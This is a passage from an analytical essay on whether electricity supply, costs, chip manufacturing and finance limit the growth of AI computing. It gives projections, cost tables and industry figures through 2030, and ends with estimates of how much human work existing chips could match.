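If AI's total capacity grows at the same rate from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it reaches 96 gigawatts at the end of 2027, 171 at the end of 2028, 305 at the end of 2029 and 545 at the end of 2030. This projection doesn't subtract old chips that operators switch off.

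For the first few years, these additions are modest compared with the growth of the world's electricity supply. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives the IEA's forecast that renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, equivalent to 114 gigawatts of average output. AI would add 75 gigawatts in 2028 but 134 in 2029. From 2029 on, each year's new AI chips, running at full power, would need more electricity than the world's new renewable generation that year could provide.

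The next table compares this path with slower ones. It assumes that the average efficiency of installed chips improves by 40 percent a year.

| Path for AI's power use | Yearly growth in power | AI capacity, end of 2030 | Yearly growth in compute | Compute in 2030 (2025 = 1) | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power frozen | None | 30 GW | 1.4-fold | 5 | 6.8 |
| Tripling by 2030 | 1.25-fold | 90 GW | 1.7-fold | 16 | 4.1 |
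| *World Energy Outlook 2026* | 1.34-fold | 130 GW | 1.9-fold | 23 | 3.7 |
| Growth rate of 2025 | 1.5-fold | 230 GW | 2.1-fold | 41 | 3.1 |
| Trend in chip sales | 1.8-fold | 545 GW | 2.5-fold | 98 | 2.5 |

The "growth rate of 2025" is the 50 percent increase in electricity use by AI-focused data centres that year, according to the IEA. This is below the 1.8-fold growth that chip sales imply. Customers may have received chips faster than they could install them, or the two organisations may define AI differently.

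Freezing power at its present level would therefore slow the growth of total AI compute without stopping it. Efficiency gains alone would take nearly seven years to increase compute tenfold, compared with two and a half years on the current trend. Seven years is optimistic, because operators could add efficient chips only by retiring old ones that still work. If efficiency improves by 28 percent a year, as it has recently in 8-bit arithmetic, a tenfold increase would take more than nine years.

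On the path in the *World Energy Outlook*, the world would have about a quarter as much AI computing in 2030 as it would if chip sales continued on their current trend. The 100-gigawatt forecast for the United States implies about the same shortfall, although Ostrovsky is optimistic about supply.

### Grid queues, turbines and voters

People who think electricity is the binding constraint mostly have the American grid in mind. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called power the "most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity, and treated how quickly a project could get power as the central issue. More recently, Amir (2026), in *Could data center growth halt by 2030*, covered a report by the research firm Gartner warning that access to power might replace silicon as the bottleneck by 2030.

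American utilities have little recent experience with growing demand. Anthropic notes that demand rose by less than 1 percent a year on average for two decades. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice" at building. The grid's thousands of parts have to work together, so engineers must study the effect of each large addition before they approve it.

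New transmission lines are the slowest part of expanding the electricity supply. Tom's Hardware reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, about as long as a large data centre, while transmission projects can take three to five times as long. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* therefore argues that delivering power matters more than the choice between gas, nuclear and solar. But some places also lack generating capacity. In 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand.

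In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, the capacity of proposed data centres far exceeds the peak demand the grid can currently support. Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA as saying that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Such figures overstate the shortage because some developers apply in several places for a project they intend to build once. Speculative applications also lengthen the queue for everyone, since the grid operator has to study them along with the serious ones.

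*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that since 2000 the power going to American data centres has risen by 19 percent a year, while grid capacity has grown by 2 percent a year. Data centres took only about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, so 19 percent growth in their power use takes up 0.95 percent of total capacity, about half of what the grid adds in a year. At these rates, data centres would absorb all the grid's growth once their share reached 10.5 percent (0.02 / 0.19), around 2030.

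Howden also estimates that to keep their share at 5 percent until 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, roughly 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid. It considers this unlikely. But data centres don't have to stay at 5 percent, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they could use as much as 12 percent of American electricity by 2028.

Delays are already common. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune she expected 50 to 60 percent of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years developers had planned for.

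Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, and transformer manufacturers are also struggling to keep up. Shortages of memory chips and advanced chip packaging hold back data centres too, so an operator who finds enough power may still have to wait for chips. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) says these bottlenecks are why the central forecast for 2030 has hardly moved since 2025, even though investment has surged.

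Political resistance has grown quickly. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Arshad links the opposition to rising electricity bills, and some evidence supports this. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20 percent in the southern Bay Area in 2025 and almost 17 percent around Dallas–Fort Worth.

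The same researchers found that data centres on four grids paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Paying the other $5.1 billion would add little to developers' budgets, since five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. Charging developers would deal with the complaint about bills, but not with objections to noise, pollution or land use. A developer that loses one local vote can build elsewhere, though that gets harder if most places vote the same way.

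### Ways around the grid

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Ho, Edelman and colleagues, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, writing for the same institute, also expects supply to keep up, mainly because developers are willing to pay more for power. At 2023 prices, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip, so doubling the electricity price would have raised the combined cost by only 9 percent. A developer with idle chips has a strong reason to pay extra for power that arrives sooner.

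Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Some American states now require large users to supply their own power, according to Arshad. As of August 2026, developers were planning about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas-fired capacity, TRT Haber reports.

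Far less than the full 180 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity is likely to run by 2030. The IEA examined on-site gas projects by satellite and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, and doubts that building on-site generation is always quicker than connecting to the grid, given the wait for turbines. Isolated sites also need spare capacity, because an AI site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that serving such a load reliably without the grid takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand. If all 180 gigawatts served isolated sites, it could therefore support 106 to 138 gigawatts of data centres.

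Factories can mass-produce solar panels and batteries, and crews can install them quickly. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*, Jigar Shah, who ran the US Department of Energy's loan office under President Biden, calls solar and storage the only way to meet the country's growth in demand. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that maximum solar output on Texas's main grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025. Because panels produce most at midday, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell over the same period from 93 percent of the price in the most expensive hour to 39 percent.

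Running a data centre on solar alone takes many panels and batteries. In a sunny place, panels produce about 20 percent of their maximum output on average, so a site that draws a constant one gigawatt needs 5 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres. It also needs 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours of darkness and weak sun. The world added about 110 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025 (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*). If those batteries can run at full output for two and a half hours on average, they hold 275 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 17 such sites. Each site would still need gas generators or a grid connection as backup for a week of cloud. Solar can therefore supply much of a site's energy quickly, but using it to supply the rest is expensive.

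Grids are built for their busiest hours and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times. That cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. If chip sales follow their trend and three-quarters of new AI capacity is in the United States, 76 gigawatts would cover American growth from the end of 2025 until about the middle of 2028.

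Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Operators dislike leaving expensive chips idle, and customers expect answers at any hour. A site could instead run on batteries during the peaks. A one-gigawatt site would need two gigawatt-hours of storage if each peak lasted two hours, but 22 gigawatt-hours if all 22 peak hours came in a single cold spell.

An advisory board to the American energy secretary found that data center operators could send some users' requests to regions where the grid had spare power, but would still need power that is always available, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Spare generating capacity also doesn't help a site if the power lines leading to it are full.

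Technology companies have signed conditional agreements to buy electricity from small modular nuclear reactors, which manufacturers intend to build largely in factories. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts these agreements at 45 gigawatts, up from 25 at the end of 2024. Few if any of the reactors will run before 2030, so they matter mainly for supply in the 2030s.

None of these methods alone could support all of the 1.8-fold growth. But if developers can get the equipment, the methods together make the low forecasts for 2030 look more like a minimum than a limit.

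### China's supply

An electricity shortage in the United States would not be a shortage everywhere. China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 percent of China's new capacity, and they run at full output only part of the time, so growth in consumption is a fairer comparison. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that consumption will grow by 5.5 percent in China and close to 2 percent in the United States in 2026.

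Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. China uses about a third of that, so 5.5 percent growth in Chinese consumption adds about 520 TWh in a year, an average of 60 gigawatts. That is twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Growth of 2 percent in the United States adds about 10 gigawatts.

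China has far fewer AI chips to run on this electricity. It owned about 15 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has a capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's. World AI computing would grow faster if China, which has the most room to add power, made or bought more chips. It would also grow faster if American companies built in places with more power, since the US grid is slower to expand.

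### Training at several sites

Local electricity supply limits the size of a single data centre more than it limits total AI compute. The largest American power plant can generate around 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky expects that training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Developers can get around this limit by training one model at several sites connected by optical fibre.

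In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After each step, the sites exchange their calculated changes and apply the average, so all the copies stay identical. Distance adds little delay, because a signal in fibre covers 3,000 kilometres in about 15 milliseconds, while a training step for a large model can last many seconds.

The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 5 trillion weights and a 16-bit change for each, the changes total 10 terabytes. A standard way of averaging them across sites has each site send about twice that, or 160 trillion bits. A pair of modern fibres carries roughly 20 trillion bits per second, so the exchange takes eight seconds on one pair and 1.6 seconds on five. Developers can avoid part of this delay by continuing to calculate while the data is sent. They can also reduce it by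 exchanging changes less often, though that may make training slightly less effective.

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Troynikov analyse a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, no more than the largest sites have now. They think developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first, since those are simpler to run.

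Spreading a training run across several sites lets a developer use spare power wherever it exists, including in places that could never support a giant data centre. It does not reduce the total power the run needs.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the grid by putting AI chips in orbit. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and in a suitable orbit a satellite is almost never in shadow. Over a year, a solar panel in such an orbit receives nearly seven times as much light as one in a sunny place on the ground, and it needs hardly any energy storage.

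At an efficiency of 25 percent, one gigawatt takes about 2.9 square kilometres of panels. All of that power ends up as heat, and with no air or water to carry it away, the satellites have to radiate it into space. A surface at absolute temperature T gives off

**heat per square metre = emissivity × σ × T⁴**

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat radiator at 60 degrees Celsius with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so one gigawatt needs at least 0.8 square kilometres of it. Sunlight falling on the radiator would raise this figure.

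Neither area is impossible to build, but rockets would have to lift all the hardware. If panels, radiators and chips together weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be very light, one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. The 75 gigawatts that the chip-sales trend adds in 2028 would take 7,500 flights, while all the world's rockets now reach orbit a few hundred times a year. Orbital sites are therefore unlikely to add much to supply before the 2030s. Operators also could not easily repair or replace failed chips.

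### A delay or a ceiling

Limits on electrical power can rule out a takeoff only if they set a level that AI can never pass. If they only cause a delay, AI still reaches a given level, but later.

Nearly all the obstacles described above are delays. Grid connection queues shorten once engineers finish their studies, and turbine shortages end once manufacturers have expanded. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that the United States is technically able to build the gas supply and power plants that AI needs, and that the main impediments are "institutional and regulatory". The IEA thinks that bottlenecks have made rapid growth less likely in the next few years, but that investment in relieving them could push demand above its forecast after 2030.

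Delays still matter a great deal. While compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay leaves AI with less than a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have had on a given date, and it gives people two more years to prepare.

Political decisions could turn a delay into something closer to a lasting limit. If most countries kept refusing new data centres, AI's power supply would stay roughly fixed, and compute could grow only through better efficiency. Local votes in one country are far less than that, but they show that public opinion can turn quickly against construction.

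The physical limit on electricity supply is much higher. World electricity use averages about 3,300 gigawatts, so AI's power demand could grow tenfold and still be less than a tenth of the present supply. That supply can also grow. Solar panels with 20 percent efficiency covering 1 percent of the world's land would produce about 60,000 gigawatts on average, 2,000 times AI's power capacity at the end of 2025. Nobody plans to build that many panels, and the cost would be enormous, but enough solar energy is available.

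Over a few months, however, supply is almost fixed, whatever the long-run limits are. A gigawatt site takes two years to build, and a new transmission line can take much longer, so an AI that began to improve rapidly would at first have only the sites already running or nearly finished. That stock is growing. Completing the 93 sites that the IEA tracks by satellite would nearly triple their capacity, from 17 gigawatts to 50.

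## Whether cost limits total AI compute

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre, so even a steep rise in its price would do little to limit AI computing. Total cost is a more serious constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. At the recent growth rate, spending would reach 3 percent around 2029 and 10 percent around 2032, and AI would have to earn far more than it does now to pay for that.

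### What a gigawatt of computing costs

Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that five years of electricity cost about a tenth as much as an H100, but their calculation covers only the chip. A data centre also needs servers, network equipment, cooling and a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, meaning the power that servers and network equipment use. That total consists of $26 billion for this equipment and $12 billion for the building, land and electrical connection.

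To compare these sums with electricity, Epoch AI converts them to yearly costs. It multiplies each by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that the owner must earn back every year to cover both the limited life of the equipment and the return investors expect. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. For a site with one gigawatt of IT power, the electricity costs

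**10⁶ kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $590 million a year**

where 1.14 allows for average cooling and electrical losses, and 0.71 is the average load as a share of the maximum.

A gigawatt of IT power supports about 479,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI's data on prices and performance imply that each GPU costs about $37,000, including memory.

| Part of the site | Capital cost | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
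|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | $18 billion | $4.29 billion | 50% |
| Rest of the servers, and networking | $8 billion | $1.95 billion | 23% |
| Building, land and electrical connection | $12 billion | $1.56 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | – | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and water | – | $0.11 billion | 1% |
| **Total** | **$38 billion** | **$8.5 billion** | |

The total is Epoch AI's, and the last small item is what remains after subtracting the others, so it is very rough.

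The site costs about $79,000 per GPU to build, and each GPU's share of the electricity costs about $6,200 over five years, or 8 percent of the capital cost. Under the 2023 assumptions of constant full power and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $10,400, or 13 percent. Electricity therefore still costs about a tenth as much as the hardware when the rest of the site is included in the capital cost.

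Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by 7 percent. The price would have to rise about 15-fold, from its present 8.3 cents to about $1.28 per kilowatt-hour, to double the total.

The useful life of the chips matters much more. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Owners replace chips partly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. If the objection were correct and transistors stopped improving, old chips would stay competitive for longer, which would partly make up for the lost progress.

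Much of a chip's price is also profit. In 2025, buyers paid about $196 billion in constant dollars for the chips in Epoch AI's sales data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components estimates that parts and assembly for four of the largest designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) cost roughly $53 billion, about 27 percent of that sum. The two figures cover slightly different sets of chips, but the gap is large enough that competition could lower prices considerably without any technical progress. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes the analyst Stacy Rasgon, who calculates that if chip designers took a margin of around 50 percent, the same capital would buy nearly 19 percent more racks.

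### The floor that electricity sets

However cheap chips become, someone has to pay for the energy they use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. At the estimated ceiling for conventional chips of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, the most that a dollar of electricity can buy is

**3.6 × 10⁷ J × 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations/J ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FP4 operations**

The GB200 site delivers about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rated FP4 operations per dollar of total cost. Cooling and other equipment use about as much energy as the GPUs, which lowers the most a dollar could buy to about 8.6 × 10²² operations, still nearly 5,000 times what it buys now. With the pessimistic ceiling of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, the remaining gain is about 250-fold. If operations per dollar keep growing at the recent rate of 49 percent a year, the 5,000-fold gain would take 21 years and the 250-fold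 gain 14.

In practice the price of computing will stop falling well before this point, because the calculation treats chips and buildings as free. If only the servers and network were free, the GB200 site would still cost about $2.3 billion a year, more than a quarter of its full cost. The cost of the building and its cooling depends mainly on how much power the site uses. So if the objection's second claim is right and energy per operation stops falling, cheaper chips could not make computing even four times cheaper. A stall in efficiency would raise the cost of AI far more than expensive electricity would.

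Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the watts used per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because operations per joule and operations per dollar have improved at about the same rate. Electricity's share of the cost has therefore not grown much, even though newer chips draw far more power than their predecessors.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200.

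The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. The score rises if halving the length more than doubles the speed. The GPU in a GB300 system costs more than the one in a GB200 system, but its faster 4-bit arithmetic gives it a score about a third better. Progress since the early 2010s has been slower, with performance per dollar doubling about every two and a half years, or growing 32 percent a year.

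Spending has grown faster than this. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar must therefore have grown about 1.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5). Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in training compute, and cheaper compute accounts for the rest. The total computing power of all new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and spending accounts for about 57 percent of that growth.

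The number of chips in each run shows the same pattern. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on trends in training compute, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and that developers trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 H100s. It expected the Stargate site in Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 GB200 chips in 2026. From GPT-4 to Abilene, the number of chips rises about 19-fold and the 16-bit speed of each chip about eightfold. Developers could raise their budgets this quickly because they started from small sums and better models attracted customers and investors.

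Budgets cannot grow at that pace for long. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about $56 million of computing at the GB200 site. If the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches nearly $30 billion after five years and $1.3 trillion after eight, more than the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in a year.

### Memory, packaging and wafers

Spending can increase total AI compute only as fast as factories can produce the chips. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI names three main bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023: advanced logic wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Logic wafers are the silicon discs on which processors are made. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory on a shared base so that data travels only a short distance between them. TSMC controls nearly all the capacity for both. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth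 memory in quantity.

According to Epoch AI, memory was perhaps the tightest of the three in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant he had seen in 25 years. A Federal Reserve note (2026) from the following July still described high-bandwidth memory as becoming a binding constraint. The companies that make memory for AI also make it for phones, cars and games consoles, so AI developers compete with those industries for supply. In 2025, demand from AI developers raised memory prices for all of them.

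Higher component prices alone would not make AI computing unaffordable. If the cost of every part doubled and chip designers passed on the increase without a markup, accelerators would cost about 27 percent more and the yearly cost of the site would rise by about 14 percent. Doubling only the price of GPU wafers would add about 3 percent to the capital cost, since Rasgon estimates that their manufacturer receives $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5 to 3 percent of that cost.

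Time limits the growth of AI compute more than money does. A factory for leading-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, comparable to a one-gigawatt data centre, and takes years to build and equip. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Memory and chip manufacturers also risk owning idle factories if demand falls, so they may expand more slowly than AI developers want.

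Even so, supply has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter. Unit sales rose by about 65 percent, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase. The third-quarter shipments equal about a tenth of all the AI computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

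### Capital spending and revenue

Four companies pay for most of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Some of this is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that it lacked equipment and sites rather than money.

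The spending now exceeds what some of these companies earn. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

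Large technology companies are borrowing to cover the gap between their spending and their cash flow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate.

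AI revenue is smaller than this spending but growing faster. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's at more than $25 billion by February. Later press reports, based on unnamed sources, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026) and OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026).

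If AI capacity grows 1.8-fold in 2026, as the trend in chip sales implies, it will reach 54 gigawatts by the end of the year, or about 39 gigawatts of IT power. Owning and running that much capacity costs about $330 billion a year, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $135 billion a year, if the press reports are right, and they also have to pay salaries and other costs. Other uses of AI, such as choosing which advertisements to show, cover part of the difference, but the industry is still building mainly because it expects future revenue.

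### How many years of growth remain

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. It adds that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year. If spending starts at S₀, grows by a factor g each year, and world output Y grows by 5 percent a year before inflation, the time to reach a share x of output is

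**years = ln(x × Y / S₀) / ln(g / 1.05)**

The table uses a starting point of $1 trillion at the end of 2026 and a world output of $120 trillion.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 1% of output | Years to 3% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, half the recent rate | 0.7 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 70%, the recent rate | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 84%, the rate in the latest quarter | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 168%, enough for compute to grow fourfold a year | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

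The last row applies if total compute has to grow as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI could outpace the industry because it started with a small share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples each year, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total.

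The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in buildings, machines and infrastructure. Spending 10 percent of output on AI would take about two-fifths of that investment, leaving much less for housing, factories and transport. Epoch AI concludes that the recent pattern of growth could continue only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that ever-larger sums of compute will keep buying comparable progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that halving the error that remains in a model takes a million times as much compute. This corresponds to

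**error ∝ compute^(−0.05)**

since a millionfold increase raised to the power of 0.05 is about 2. Developers have already paid for one such halving. Ord thinks that the one after next is probably out of reach, and he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

The trends in training costs support his arithmetic. If compute grows fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years. Over that time, the cost of a training run, growing 3.5-fold a year, rises about 47,000-fold. A run that costs $56 million today would cost $2.6 trillion, so even the next halving looks unaffordable without much cheaper computing or better methods.

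*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion from the supply of compute alone. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. Epoch AI's figures imply about the same slowdown if spending stops growing. Training compute now grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, while performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, about a quarter as much.

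Neither argument shows that AI will stop becoming more useful. A small cut in error can turn a program that needs constant correction into one that can finish a job unaided, and customers pay much more for the latter. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, while no model's error rate fell by close to that factor.

### The case that revenue will pay for more

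If better models bring in enough revenue, developers can spend it on the next round of growth or borrow against future sales. Anthropic has already borrowed in this way. When it announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion that investors lent for the project.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with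 similar support from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. However, the evidence covers one company during a boom, and the guarantors of Anthropic's debts are also suppliers. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales just as it had to cover those debts. An article in The Information instead calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites a forecast that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment.

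The more human work AI takes over, the more growth its revenue can support. A site that costs $38 billion has to earn $8.5 billion a year, or about $220 billion a year for each trillion dollars of new sites. Spending 3 percent of world output in 2029 would mean about $4 trillion of new sites, which would have to earn about an extra $900 billion a year. Workers receive roughly half of world output, so that is a little over 1 percent of what the world pays for labour. AI could plausibly earn that much by doing a modest share of office work, but the next year's sites would need additional revenue on top of that.

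If revenue disappoints and spending stays at $1 trillion a year, compute will still grow. If performance per dollar rises by 49 percent a year, the installed stock would be about 12 times as large after five years; if it rises by 30 percent a year, the stock would be eight times as large. On the present trend, it would be nearly 100 times as large. Flat spending would pay for about 33 gigawatts of new sites a year, including all overheads, and bring AI's total capacity to roughly 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The International Energy Agency's forecast implies about 130 gigawatts. If that forecast is right, delays in power supply would hold AI back before a shortage of money did.

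## Whether a takeoff needs more hardware

The last of the objection's five claims is that a dangerous takeoff needs more computing than the limits on power and money allow. Chips already in use could do the work of millions of people, if AI could do all of that work, while only about 10,000 people work at the leading AI developers. It is uncertain whether millions of AI researchers could keep improving AI without more chips. That depends largely on how far good research can replace experiments that need a lot of computing, and a study of four AI companies produced two opposite results on this question.

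### The work that existing chips could do

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many people OpenAI's computers could match on the tasks that AI can already do. In 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic utilisation. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends gives about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

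Converting tokens into human work is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the chips' output by the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s often assumed for a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

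The world's stock of AI chips is much larger, equal to more than 15 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. This count compares chips by their rated 8-bit speed, and Epoch AI cautions that it is most accurate for training, because memory often limits the speed of running a model. Estimates of token output are therefore a better guide to how much work the chips could do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text is in the model's context.

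The next table converts both rates into hours of human work per day and into the number of people, each working eight hours a day, needed to do that work.

| Tokens per hour of human work | At 500 million tokens per second | At 20 billion tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (the speed of thought) | 1.4 billion hours, 180 million people | 58 billion hours, 7.2 billion people |
| 100,000 | 430 million hours, 54 million people | 17 billion hours, 2.2 billion people |
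| 1 million | 43 million hours, 5.4 million people | 1.7 billion hours, 220 million people |

Research involves long programs and documents, so the slower rate is more realistic. Even the lowest figure in the table, 5.4 million people, is more than 500 times the staff of the leading developers.

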